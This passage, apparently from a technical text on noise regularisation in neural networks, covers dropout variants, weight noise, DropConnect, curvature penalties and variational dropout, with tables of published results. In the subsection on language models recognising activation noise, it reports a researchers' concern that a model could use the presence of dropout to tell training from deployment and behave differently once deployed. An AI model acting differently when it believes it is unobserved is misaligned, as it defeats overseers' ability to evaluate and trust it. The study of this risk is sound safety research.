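Srivastava and colleagues compared the two masks in their 2014 paper, matching σ to p in every layer. On handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units had an average test error of 1.08% with binary dropout and 0.95% with Gaussian dropout, over ten random seeds. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network had an error of 12.6% with binary dropout and 12.5% with Gaussian dropout. The reported spread was 0.04 points for each digit result and 0.1 for each CIFAR-10 result.

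The difference on digits is 13 test images out of 10,000, which is small but too large for the choice of seeds to explain. The difference on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance. Since the variances matched, the amount of noise can't explain the digit result. Srivastava and colleagues point out that, for a given mean and variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy (the least predictable draws) and the binary mask the lowest. They suggest that high entropy might work slightly better, but call the results preliminary.

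### Masks between zero and one

In *Continuous Dropout*, Shen, Tian and colleagues (2019) make the most extensive case for continuous masks. They took the idea from the brain, where the activity of neurons varies continuously rather than being simply on or off. One of their masks is uniform between 0 and 1. The other is normal around 0.5, with values clipped to between 0 and 1. Both have mean 0.5, the same as an unscaled binary mask with p = 0.5.

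The table gives test errors averaged over 30 repetitions of each experiment, or ten for ImageNet. In each repetition, all the methods started from the same initial weights. The ImageNet figures are top-five errors. NORB contains pictures of objects against random backgrounds.

| Data set | No dropout | Binary, p = 0.5 | Uniform | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 800 ReLU units | 1.15% | 1.06% | 0.96% | 0.95% |
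| MNIST, two layers of 800 logistic units | 1.58% | 1.35% | 1.21% | 1.15% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.67% | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.65% | 10.55% | 10.47% | 10.18% |
| SVHN | 2.09% | 2.00% | 1.92% | 1.93% |
| NORB | 3.55% | 3.33% | 3.29% | 3.15% |
| ImageNet | – | 8.86% | 8.08% | 7.99% |

The normal mask outperformed binary dropout in every row, and the paired statistical tests leave little doubt that the differences are real for these settings. The largest difference is on ImageNet, but it is the hardest to interpret. Shen and colleagues took a published network that had already been trained with binary dropout and continued training it with the other methods. They credit the binary result to the network's original developers, so binary dropout may not have received the same extra training.

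Shen and colleagues explain the improvement in terms of co-adaptation. They drew 10,000 masks for each of ten inputs and measured the covariance between pairs of units in the same layer, which is how much the two units' values vary together. The covariances were more concentrated around zero in the networks with continuous masks.

That measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose two units in the next layer receive activation y_j through weights a_j and b_j. The covariance that the masks cause between their inputs is

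(variance of the mask) × Σ_j a_j b_j y_j².

An unscaled binary mask with p = 0.5 has a variance of 1/4, and the uniform mask has a variance of 1/12. With identical weights, the uniform mask therefore gives a third of the covariance. But it also gives a third of the variance of each input, so the correlation between the inputs doesn't change. A smaller covariance may show only that the uniform mask adds weaker noise.

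They also derive a penalty for logistic units that includes products of different weights, and contrast it with an earlier formula for binary dropout that contains only squared weights. Their derivation assumes only that the weighted sum is approximately normal. They justify this assumption for the uniform mask with the central limit theorem, which applies equally to a binary mask. So the two formulas differ mostly because of the approximations used to derive them.

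### Amount or shape?

To compare the amounts of noise, we can double the masks of Shen and colleagues so that they have mean 1, which multiplies their variances by four. The uniform mask then has variance 1/3. Binary dropout that keeps units with probability p, also scaled to mean 1, has variance (1 − p)/p. This equals 1/3 when p = 0.75, so the uniform mask has the same variance as dropping a quarter of the units. Shen and colleagues compared it only with binary dropout that dropped half of them.

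The variance of the normal mask is unclear. The paper gives the options for σ² as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which makes these numbers variances. But it also states that nearly all draws fall between 0 and 1 at 0.2 and 0.3, which is roughly true only if the numbers are standard deviations, and it gives the variance for ImageNet as 0.3². If 0.3 is the variance, clipping sets 36% of the mask entries to exactly 0 or 1, so the "continuous" mask is partly binary. If 0.3 is the standard deviation, clipping affects about 10% of the entries.

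| Mask | Variance after rescaling to mean 1 | Binary p with the same variance |
|---|---|---|
| Binary baseline | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Normal, variance 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Normal, variance 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

On either reading, the continuous masks added less noise than the baseline. Shen and colleagues tested ten values of σ from 0.1 to 1.0 on handwritten digits, and the normal mask beat binary dropout at every one. They concluded that the improvement comes mainly from the distribution and not from the freedom to adjust σ. But clipping keeps the variance below the baseline's however large σ becomes, and as σ grows, the clipped mask approaches binary dropout with p = 0.5. All ten settings therefore had less noise than the baseline, so the experiment can't separate the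 effect of the noise's shape from the effect of its amount.

The CIFAR-10 result makes the amount of noise a plausible explanation. Dropout acted on a single layer of only 128 units, and dropping half of them reduced the error only from 10.65% to 10.55%. Milder binary dropout might have helped more. However, Srivastava and colleagues found that the digit error hardly changed for p between 0.4 and 0.8, although their layers had 2,048 units and their finding may not exclude a difference of 0.1 points. Running binary dropout at p = 0.65 and 0.75 would have settled the question.

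An attempt to repeat the digit comparison did not find the improvement. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Dropout*, trained the same arrangement of two layers of 800 units five times with each method:

| Method | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 accuracy, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 98.23% | 94.83% | 76.44% |
| Binary dropout | 98.46% | 94.84% | 76.67% |
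| Gaussian dropout | 98.45% | 95.02% | 76.62% |
| Uniform mask | 98.50% | 94.86% | 76.76% |
| Continuous dropout of Shen and colleagues | 98.45% | 94.92% | 76.90% |

On MNIST, the four kinds of dropout differ by at most 0.05 points, and repeated runs of a single method varied by at least that much. The differences on the other data sets are also small and don't consistently favour one shape of noise. The networks with binary dropout had an error rate of about 1.5%, compared with 1.06% for Shen and colleagues, so the training must have differed and this isn't an exact replication. Xie and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which beat all four kinds of dropout. That gives them a reason to neglect the older methods, but no obvious reason to treat binary and Gaussian dropout differently.

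A recent comparison in *PerNodeDrop* (Omathil, 2025) also shows little difference between binary and Gaussian dropout when each can use its own best rate. Omathil tried rates from 0 to 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and the Reuters articles. On CIFAR-10, the lowest validation loss was 0.836 for binary dropout and 0.854 for Gaussian dropout, though the Gaussian network had slightly higher accuracy (71.1% against 70.8%). On the Reuters articles, both losses were 0.083. These figures come from the best points in individual training runs, so they are weak evidence that either method is better.

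The results suggest that the shape of multiplicative noise matters little for accuracy once its variance is right. The 2014 digit result is the best evidence against this, because it compared noise types with matched variances, but it covers only one small data set.

### Additive noise as a smoothness penalty

Additive noise has a size of its own, so it penalises something different. The classic analysis is by Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, who considered small noise on a network's inputs. (Tikhonov regularisation is a family of penalties on the slopes and higher derivatives of a function.)

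Take a network with one input x, output y(x) and target t. Add noise with mean 0 and variance η² to the input. For small noise, the average squared error is approximately

(y − t)² + η²(y′)² + η²(y − t)y″,

where y′ is the slope of the output and y″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The middle term penalises steep functions. The last term is awkward because it can be negative, in which case it would reward the network for bending.

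Bishop's main result is that the last term can be ignored at the minimum. A sufficiently flexible network trained on plenty of data learns the average target for each input, apart from a small shift caused by the noise. The average of y − t is then proportional to η², so the whole term is proportional to η⁴. This leaves the penalty η²(y′)², or, with several inputs, η² times the sum of the squared slopes. Bishop notes that one can therefore minimise this penalty directly, without adding noise.

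For a linear model, the slopes are the weights, so the penalty is ordinary weight decay. This is why noise on the thermometer readings ruled out the large opposed weights.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended this to noise on the hidden layers. They add normal noise to the inputs and to every layer except the output. If J_k holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to the activations of layer k, and the loss is half the squared error, the main part of the penalty is

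½ Σ_k σ_k² ‖J_k‖²,

where σ_k² is the noise variance in layer k and ‖J_k‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. With squared error, this is the previous section's penalty for dropout in deep networks without the squared activations.

Functions that oscillate quickly have steep slopes. The average squared slope of sin(ωx) is ω²/2, so doubling the frequency quadruples the penalty. Camuto and colleagues therefore describe the noise as a penalty on high frequencies. The penalty is strongest in the later layers because noise from every earlier layer passes through them.

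In networks with 256 units per layer, the formula was larger than all the terms it neglects, both at random starting weights and over the first 100 training steps, for noise variances from 0.1 to 4. On images of house numbers, networks trained with the formula had test losses similar to those of networks trained with noise throughout training. When six-layer networks learned a sum of ten sine waves, those trained with noise learned less of the high-frequency components. Networks trained with noise also tended to give better calibrated predictions, so that answers given with 80% confidence, for example, were closer to being right 80% of the time.

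### Escaping additive noise by rescaling

A network can weaken the effect of additive noise by enlarging its activations and shrinking the next weights to match. In a layer of ReLU units, multiplying the incoming weights and biases by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c makes the slopes of the output with respect to the activations c times smaller, so that layer's penalty falls by a factor of c².

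In the small network of the first section, the hidden activations are 1.5 and 0.5 and the outgoing weights are 2 and 1. Additive noise with σ = 0.2 on the two activations adds

½ × 0.04 × (2² + 1²) = 0.1

to the average loss. After a tenfold rescaling, the outgoing weights are 0.2 and 0.1, and the noise adds only 0.001. The network still computes the same function, so it is exactly as prone to overfitting as before. Nothing in the noise penalty stops c from growing, and gradient descent lowers the penalty by letting it grow.

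With multiplicative noise of the same σ, the addition is

½ × 0.04 × ((2 × 1.5)² + (1 × 0.5)²) = 0.185,

both before and after the rescaling. Each term contains an activation multiplied by its outgoing weight, and c cancels in the product. A network can reduce multiplicative noise only by changing what it computes or by spreading the work over more units, as the previous section described.

Weight decay limits the escape, since the larger incoming weights also cost something. In the small network, the squares of the four incoming weights sum to 1.5625 and those of the two outgoing weights sum to 5. With λ = 0.01, the total charge for weight decay and noise is

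½ × 0.01 × (1.5625c² + 5/c²) + ½ × 0.04 × 5/c²,

which is smallest at c = 2. The noise then adds 0.025 to the loss instead of 0.1. Additive noise in a hidden layer therefore works better together with weight decay, or with some other mechanism that fixes the scale of the activations. Logistic units have such a mechanism built in, because their outputs can't exceed 1. Noise on the inputs is also safe, because the training data fix their size.

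### Gradients with heavy tails

Noise on activations also makes the gradients random. This randomness helped in the LSTMs that Wei and colleagues trained with dropout, but Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021) found the opposite for Gaussian noise in the follow-up study, *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*. They compared networks trained with the noise to networks trained only with its average effect on the loss. The networks trained only with the average effect performed better, in a variety of fully connected and convolutional networks.

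Their explanation is that normal noise on the activations doesn't produce normal noise in the gradients. The gradient for a weight is the product of an activation and an error signal, and the noise disturbs both. The product of two normal variables has heavy tails, meaning it takes extreme values much more often than a normal variable does. For example, the product of two independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1 also has variance 1, but its absolute value exceeds 4 about 0.65% of the time, roughly 100 times as often as for a single normal variable.

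Multiplicative noise can have even heavier tails, because each layer multiplies numbers that earlier layers have already multiplied by random factors. Under additive noise, the disturbed activations keep roughly normal tails in every layer. The bounds that Camuto and colleagues prove for the gradients under multiplicative noise allow heavier tails as networks get deeper, but they don't show that every network has such tails.

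Camuto and colleagues also find that the gradient noise is lopsided. In their mathematical model of training, noise that is heavy-tailed and lopsided can pull the weights away from the minima of the loss. This is a possible drawback of both kinds of Gaussian noise. It doesn't contradict the LSTM results, because those concerned binary masks and a different type of network. Whether gradient noise helps seems to depend on the architecture and the data as well as on the noise.

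### Noise on word embeddings

Additive noise was briefly popular for fine-tuning language models to follow instructions. In 2023, Jain and colleagues introduced NEFTune, which adds uniform random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. When a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was fine-tuned on one instruction dataset, NEFTune raised its score from about 30% to 65% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model judges which of two answers is better.

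The fine-tuned models also wrote much longer answers, and automatic judges tend to score longer answers higher. Jain and colleagues found that making a model write more did not reproduce the whole gain, but the original AlpacaEval score is still a poor guide to how much the noise improved the answers. A version of AlpacaEval released in 2024 corrects for length. Hugging Face, which maintains widely used machine-learning software, added NEFTune to its fine-tuning library as an option.

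### Can a language model tell the difference?

A network may process different kinds of noise differently even if it reaches similar accuracy after training with each. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) asked eight openly available language models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, directly about the noise.

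They disturbed the activations only while the model processed one target sentence in the prompt. In every layer, they either applied binary dropout with the usual rescaling or added Gaussian noise of a fixed size. The prompt ended with a multiple-choice question, and the model's most likely next token counted as its answer. Each test used at least 1,000 samples.

In the easiest task, the models had to say which of two sentences Fornasiere and colleagues had disturbed with noise. When the noise was strong enough, all eight models were right about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. But the noise might have drawn the models towards the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To check this, the researchers disturbed one of the two sentences and asked a different question, such as which sentence was about animals. Every model had a range of noise strengths at which it could locate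 the disturbance and still answered more than 95% of these questions correctly. The researchers used only this range in the later tests.

In the next experiment, each model was shown a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed. Without a disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strength tested, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for Gaussian noise. The models rarely answered yes when asked whether an English sentence was in French, so the increase was not just a general tendency to answer yes.

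Naming the disturbance was much harder. Only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, became more accurate as both kinds of disturbance grew stronger. Qwen3-32B had a strong habit of answering "dropout":

| What the researchers applied | Correct at the weakest setting | Correct at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.4% | 14.5% |

Averaged over the two kinds, accuracy at the strongest settings is only about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Tests with other labels provide better evidence. The model had almost no initial preference between "masking" and "jitter", and when given those choices it correctly identified Gaussian noise up to 86.7% of the time. Fornasiere and colleagues also tried 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", and none produced the same pattern. The model therefore seems to connect the disturbance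 with the meaning of the words.

Most of the models also learned the distinction from labelled examples in the prompt. With up to nine pairs of examples, three models averaged over 75% accuracy, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near chance. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that "dropout" meant noise, the two Qwen models learned less well. This again suggests that they already associated each disturbance with its correct name.

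These results don't show that a model could distinguish binary dropout from Gaussian dropout, because the Gaussian noise was additive and both forms of dropout are multiplicative. The two disturbances also differed in strength, although Qwen3-32B could learn from examples to tell them apart even when both were strong. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that a simple statistical test on the activations could also separate them. It remains unexplained how a model links the disturbance to a word, especially since none of the eight models was trained with either disturbance, according to their documentation.

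Fornasiere and colleagues raise a safety concern about models trained with dropout. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, so a model could use its presence to distinguish training from deployment, and behave differently once deployed. They have not tested whether any model does this, and suggest studying models trained with dropout next.

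## Noise on the weights

Weight noise, unlike activation noise, directly perturbs the parameters that gradient descent adjusts, so its effect depends closely on the curvature of the loss.

### Training with disturbed weights

With additive weight noise, the program draws a random number for every weight at each step, usually from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², and adds it to the weight. It runs a batch forward and backward through the disturbed network to get the gradients, then discards the noise and applies those gradients to the original weights:

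w ← w − η ∇L(w + σε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a list of independent normal numbers with variance 1. With multiplicative weight noise, the disturbed weights are w(1 + σε) instead.

The early work gave mixed results on generalisation. Murray and Edwards (1992), in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalization and Learning Trajectory*, found all three benefits on two classification problems. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, found that input noise helped with both a classification problem and a regression problem, but weight noise helped only with the classification problem.

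Recurrent networks use the same weights at every time step, so training can either draw new weight noise at each step or keep one draw for the whole sequence. Jim, Horne and Giles compared such options in *Effects of Noise on Convergence and Generalization in Recurrent Networks* and found that a controlled amount of weight noise could improve both convergence and generalisation.

### DropConnect

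In *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect* (2013), Wan, Zeiler and colleagues applied dropout to individual connections. Each weight keeps its value with probability p and becomes zero otherwise. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs therefore needs a million mask entries for each example, while dropout needs a thousand.

Sharing one mask across a batch of 128 examples would use less memory, but Wan and colleagues found that it didn't regularise the network enough. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, separate masks for one batch would take up 8 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers. They stored each entry as a single bit, which reduced this to 256 megabytes.

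The DropConnect paper also changes how the finished network makes predictions. With ReLU units, scaling the weights only approximates the average output over random masks, so the paper instead treats each unit's input as normally distributed, with mean p Σ w_j y_j and variance p(1 − p) Σ w_j² y_j². Here p is the probability of keeping a weight, w_j are the weights, and y_j are the activations from the layer below. The method draws 1,000 values from this distribution, applies the activation function to each, and averages the results.

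The table gives their test errors with half the weights or units dropped. Each figure is an average over five networks, except those for the small CIFAR-10 network.

| Data set | No dropping | Dropout | DropConnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU units | 1.62% | 1.28% | 1.20% |
| MNIST, logistic units | 1.78% | 1.38% | 1.55% |
| MNIST, tanh units | 1.65% | 1.58% | 1.36% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 23.5% | 19.7% | 18.7% |
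| CIFAR-10, larger network | 11.18% | 11.52% | 11.10% |
| SVHN | 2.26% | 2.25% | 2.23% |
| NORB | 4.48% | 3.96% | 4.14% |

DropConnect did better than dropout in five of the seven rows, but the SVHN difference is smaller than the spread between runs. On MNIST, the better method depended on the activation function. Neither method is clearly better overall, and the paper's theory doesn't distinguish them either, because the upper bound that Wan and colleagues prove on the network's capacity to fit random labels shrinks in proportion to p for both.

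The DropConnect paper became known for a record error of 0.21% on MNIST, achieved by combining the votes of five networks trained on cropped, rotated and rescaled digits. Five networks trained in the same way without dropping any weights or units also reached 0.21%, so DropConnect doesn't explain the record.

### The penalty on curvature

To find the average effect of small weight noise, we can expand the loss around the current weights. If each weight w_i moves by a small amount δ_i, the loss changes by about

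Σ_i g_i δ_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij δ_i δ_j,

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. The first sum averages to zero because the noise has mean 0. In the second sum, every term with i ≠ j also averages to zero because the weights receive independent noise. Only the diagonal terms remain. For additive noise, the average loss is about

L(w) + (σ²/2) Σ_i H_ii,

and for multiplicative noise, where δ_i = σ w_i ε_i, it is about

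L(w) + (σ²/2) Σ_i w_i² H_ii.

Additive noise therefore penalises the sum of the curvatures, and multiplicative noise multiplies each curvature by the square of its weight.

The small network from the first section has inputs 1 and 2, hidden units with incoming weights (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −0.25), and output weights 2 and 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the curvature for each weight is the square of the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The curvatures are 4 and 16 for the first hidden unit's incoming weights, 1 and 4 for the second's, and 2.25 and 0.25 for the output weights, for a total of 27.5. Additive noise with σ = 0.1 raises the average loss by about half the noise variance times this total, which is 0.005 × 27.5, or about 0.14. This more than doubles the original loss of 0.125.

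More than half of that increase comes from one weight of 0.5, which connects the larger input to the hidden unit with the larger output weight. Under multiplicative noise, that weight contributes only 0.25 × 16 = 4 to a total of 15.5, and the output weight of 2 contributes 9. Multiplicative noise with σ = 0.1 adds about 0.08 to the loss.

(The multiplicative formula holds only if the program differentiates the noisy loss correctly. Take a single weight with loss ½(w − 1)². Averaged over multiplicative noise, this is ½(w − 1)² + ½σ²w², which is smallest at w = 1/(1 + σ²). The correct gradient includes the factor 1 + σε, because the disturbed weight is w(1 + σε). If the program instead computes the gradient at the disturbed weight and applies it unchanged, the average gradient is w − 1, and training settles at 1 as though there were no noise. This is a likely reason for a warning in *Objective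 functions of online weight noise injection training algorithms for MLPs* (2011). For additive noise, the training algorithm analysed there minimises the average error of the noisy network, but for multiplicative noise it minimises something else. DropConnect avoids the problem because Wan and colleagues multiply the gradient by the mask.)

The penalty is an average over draws of the noise, and a single draw also pushes the gradient in a random direction. *S-SGD* (Sung, Choi and colleagues, 2020) reduces this randomness by averaging two gradients, one computed with the noise added to the weights and the other with the same noise subtracted. For a single weight w and a draw of size n, the terms proportional to n cancel, so the average loss at w + n and w − n is about L(w) + ½n²L″(w), where the second term is the curvature penalty.

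Sung and colleagues made the noise proportional to the overall size of each layer's weights, and 0.4 times that size worked best. For ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, the method raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.17% to 92.62%, and it improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.5 to 2 percentage points across several networks. Each step requires twice as much computation. But when they used the paired noise only in the later stages and shortened training to keep total computation the same, ResNet-20 still reached 92.55% on CIFAR-10 and improved from 68.26% to 69.57% on CIFAR-100.

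### Moving along the perfect fits

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways. The weights that bring the loss to zero often form a continuous curve or surface. Ordinary gradient descent stops at the first point it reaches there, but noise can keep the weights moving.

Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, worked out where they go. Write R for the noise penalty divided by σ², so that R is half the sum of the curvatures for additive weight noise. Averaged over the noise, a training step is approximately

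w ← w − η∇L(w) − ησ²∇R(w).

When the weights are far from a perfect fit, the ordinary gradient dominates and brings them close to zero loss over a number of steps of order 1/η. On the set of perfect fits that gradient vanishes, so the much weaker second term determines how the weights move. Part of this term may push the weights off the set, which raises the loss. The ordinary gradient then pushes them back, so only movement along the set accumulates.

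Shalova and colleagues prove that, as the learning rate and the noise go to zero, the training path approaches a smooth descent of R along the set of perfect fits. This second, slower phase takes on the order of 1/(ησ²) steps. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the first phase takes about 100 steps and the second about 10,000.

They illustrate this with a loss function of two weights, in which the weight settings that fit the data perfectly form a circle. Gradient descent without noise stops where it first reaches the circle. With additive weight noise, the weights drift slowly along the circle to where the valley of low loss is wider.

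Other kinds of training noise work more slowly or not at all. Li, Wang and Arora showed earlier that random errors added to the training labels also move the weights towards lower curvature, but this takes on the order of 1/(η²σ²) steps, which is a million in the same example. The noise from using small batches has no effect on either time scale, because at a perfect fit every training example has zero loss and zero gradient, so it doesn't matter which ones are in the batch. Combining small batches with dropout or DropConnect therefore gives the same slow movement as dropout or DropConnect alone.

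The theorem requires a smooth loss, a smooth set of perfect fits and a starting point near that set. With a softmax output and the usual classification loss, no finite weights bring the loss to exactly zero, so the theory applies most naturally to squared error. The theorem also describes the limit as the noise goes to zero, whereas Wan and colleagues dropped half of the weights. It does not by itself imply anything about accuracy on new data. Shalova and colleagues point out that the penalty for multiplicative Gaussian noise closely resembles "relative flatness", a measure for which Petzka and colleagues proved generalisation guarantees, but the two formulas are not identical.

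### Deleting weights or nudging them

The theory also gives a simple description of binary DropConnect when the drop rate is small. Let L_(−j) be the loss after setting weight j to zero and leaving the others alone. The penalty, again divided by σ², is

R(w) = Σ_j w_j g_j + Σ_j [L_(−j) − L(w)].

The first sum arises because DropConnect slightly enlarges the weights it keeps. At a perfect fit, the gradient and the loss are both zero, so only the sum of the losses from deleting each weight in turn remains. The corresponding penalty for Gaussian noise is ½ Σ_j w_j² H_jj, which depends only on the curvature at the current weights.

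The two agree exactly if the loss is a quadratic function of each weight when the others stay fixed. In that case

L_(−j) = L(w) − w_j g_j + ½ w_j² H_jj,

with no further terms. Adding this up over the weights and substituting it into R(w) cancels the gradient terms and leaves the Gaussian penalty. Linear networks with squared error meet the condition, even with many layers, as long as the network doesn't use the same weight in several places. Doubling one weight then doubles its contribution to the output, so the squared error is quadratic in that weight.

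ReLU networks meet this condition only while no unit switches on or off. Consider a hidden unit with two inputs of 1, incoming weights of 1 and −2, and an outgoing weight of 3. Its weighted sum is −1, so it outputs zero. Suppose zero is the correct contribution. Small changes to any of the three weights leave the contribution at zero, so all the curvatures are zero and weak Gaussian noise adds no penalty. But deleting the weight of −2 makes the sum 1 and the contribution 3, which gives a squared error of 9. Binary DropConnect therefore penalises the unit for relying on a negative weight to keep its output at zero.

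The opposite can happen at a sharp but shallow dip in the loss. If the curvature at w = 1 is 100 but the loss never rises above 0.5, the Gaussian penalty for that weight is 50 and the deletion penalty is at most 0.5. The Gaussian formula fails here unless the noise is much narrower than the dip.

### A toy network

A very small network makes it easier to compare noise on weights with noise on activations. The following example is an illustration and not a model of any practical network. It has a single input equal to 1 and n linear hidden units. Unit i has incoming weight u_i and outgoing weight v_i, so its activation is u_i and the output is

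Σ_i v_i u_i.

The target is 1 and the loss is the squared error. Every choice of weights for which the products add up to 1 is a perfect fit, and all of these compute the same function. Noise with mean 0 then adds exactly the variance of the output to the average loss:

| Noise | Addition to the average loss |
|---|---|
| Dropout, binary or Gaussian | σ² Σ(u_i v_i)² |
| Additive noise on activations | σ² Σ v_i² |
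| Additive noise on weights | σ² Σ(u_i² + v_i²) + nσ⁴ |
| Multiplicative noise on weights | (2σ² + σ⁴) Σ(u_i v_i)² |

The σ⁴ terms appear because noise on an incoming weight and noise on the matching outgoing weight multiply each other. For additive weight noise, these terms add a constant independent of the weights. Apart from that constant, the penalty is L2 weight decay with λ = 2σ².

The next table compares three perfect fits in a network with four units and σ = 0.1:

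| Noise | One unit, u = v = 1 | Four units, u = v = 0.5 | One unit, u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| Additive, activations | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| Additive, weights | 0.0204 | 0.0204 | 1.0005 |
| Multiplicative, weights | 0.0201 | 0.0050 | 0.0201 |

In the first and third columns, the other three units have weights of zero.

Like dropout, multiplicative weight noise imposes a smaller penalty when units share the work, and sharing it equally among four units divides both penalties by four. The penalty from weight noise is about twice that from dropout because weight noise disturbs both weights on each path.

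Additive weight noise balances the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit, but does not favor using more or fewer units. For a given product u_i v_i, the sum u_i² + v_i² is smallest when the two weights have equal magnitude, and it then equals twice the magnitude of the product. If the products add up to 1, the minimum total is therefore 2, whether one unit supplies all of it or four units share it.

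The last column gives the results for unbalanced weights. The dropout penalty is the same as with u = v = 1, because the product is unchanged. The penalty from additive activation noise is a hundred times smaller, which is the rescaling effect described in the previous section. The penalty from additive weight noise is about 50 times larger, because an error of 0.1 in the outgoing weight is multiplied by an activation of 10. A network can therefore be robust to dropout but very sensitive to changes in its weights.

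Movement along the perfect fits can be slow in the toy network. With one unit, the perfect fits form the curve uv = 1. Ordinary gradient descent with small steps hardly changes u² − v², since the loss depends only on the product uv. Additive weight noise shrinks this difference by a fraction of about 4ησ² per step. With η = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, a unit with a large incoming weight reaches a nearly perfect fit in a few dozen steps, but then takes about 140,000 more to move from u = 10 and v = 0.1 to u = 1.1 and v = 0.91. Dropout would not move a single unit along the curve, because the dropout penalty is the same everywhere on it.

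### Learning the noise level for each weight

So far, the programmer has chosen σ. But some weights can tolerate far more noise than others, so it makes sense to learn a separate σ for each weight during training. Minimising the average loss alone would shrink the noise to zero, so the objective also needs a term that rewards noise.

Hinton and van Camp found such a term in their 1993 paper *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* by considering how much information a weight contains. A weight that works only at 0.73152 takes more digits to write down than one that works anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. Adding noise limits the number of useful digits, and a network whose weights contain little information can memorise less of its training set.

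Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, made this practical for large networks. He gives every weight its own mean μ_i and noise variance σ_i², and minimises

(average loss over the noise) + KL(Q‖P).

Here Q is the distribution of the noisy weights, P is the prior, and the KL divergence measures the information needed to specify a draw from Q to someone who knows only P. Gal and Ghahramani used the same kind of variational inference to interpret dropout. If the noise is fixed and the prior is uniform, the KL term is constant, and the method reduces to ordinary additive weight noise.

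When the noise can vary, the curvature determines how much of it each weight gets. For normal noise of any size, the derivative of the average loss with respect to σ_i² is exactly half the average curvature over the noise. With a normal prior of variance s², setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives

1/σ_i² = 1/s² + average curvature for weight i.

Suppose s = 0.1. A weight that has no influence on the loss keeps a standard deviation of 0.1, while one with a curvature of 9,900 has a standard deviation of 0.01. The loss is summed over all the training examples, so the curvature grows with the data. With a hundred times as many examples, the second weight's standard deviation would fall to about 0.001. This method avoids the main objection to Monte Carlo dropout with a fixed rate, which is that its uncertainty need not shrink as data accumulate.

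Computing the curvature of a large network is expensive, so Graves replaces it with the average squared gradient, which is accurate when the network models the data well. He tested the method on TIMIT speech with a recurrent network of about 140,000 weights:

| Training method | Speech sounds wrongly recognised | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation except early stopping | 27.1% | 44 |
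| L2 penalty | 27.4% | 59 |
| Fixed weight noise, σ = 0.075 | 25.4% | 220 |
| Fixed weight noise, learned normal prior | 24.7% | 260 |
| Learned weight noise and prior | 23.8% | 384 |

Fixed noise accounts for about half of the total improvement. The last two networks also had a small advantage because they didn't need early stopping, so Graves could train them on the 184 recordings (about 5% of the data) that he had to set aside as a validation set for the others. The main drawback was training time, since the best network needed almost nine times as many passes through the data as the one without noise.

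### Variational dropout

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, used the equivalence between Gaussian dropout and weight noise to learn the amount of dropout noise.

The equivalence is exact only if the outgoing weights of a unit share one factor and each example gets a new draw. Suppose an activation of 1 feeds two units through weights of 1. Gaussian dropout might send 1.2 to both, while independent weight noise might send 1.2 to one and 0.9 to the other. Taken separately, each receiving unit still has the same distribution of inputs in both cases. For weights θ_i and activations y_i, it is normal with

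mean Σ y_i θ_i and variance σ² Σ y_i² θ_i².

The two methods differ only in how the inputs of different units vary together.

This formula also makes independent weight noise much faster to compute. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the program can draw the 1,000 sums directly instead of drawing a million noisy weights. Kingma and colleagues call this the local reparameterisation trick. One pass through the data took 7.4 seconds with the trick, compared with 1,635 seconds when the program drew separate weights for every example.

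Drawing one set of noisy weights for the whole batch is also fast, but all the examples then share the same random errors, which don't average out. In one comparison early in training, the top layer's gradients had about six times as much variance with shared weights as with the local method. Shared errors may also be why using a single DropConnect mask per batch worked badly for Wan and colleagues.

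To learn σ², Kingma and colleagues needed a prior. Ordinary dropout training adjusts the weights θ only to reduce the average loss. For this to count as variational inference, the KL term must not depend on θ, and they show that only one prior satisfies this condition. It is the log-uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of a weight's size, so that a weight is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 1 and 10. For independent weight noise, the reward for noise is then approximately, for each weight,

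½ ln σ² + 1.16σ² − 1.50σ⁴ + 0.59σ⁶,

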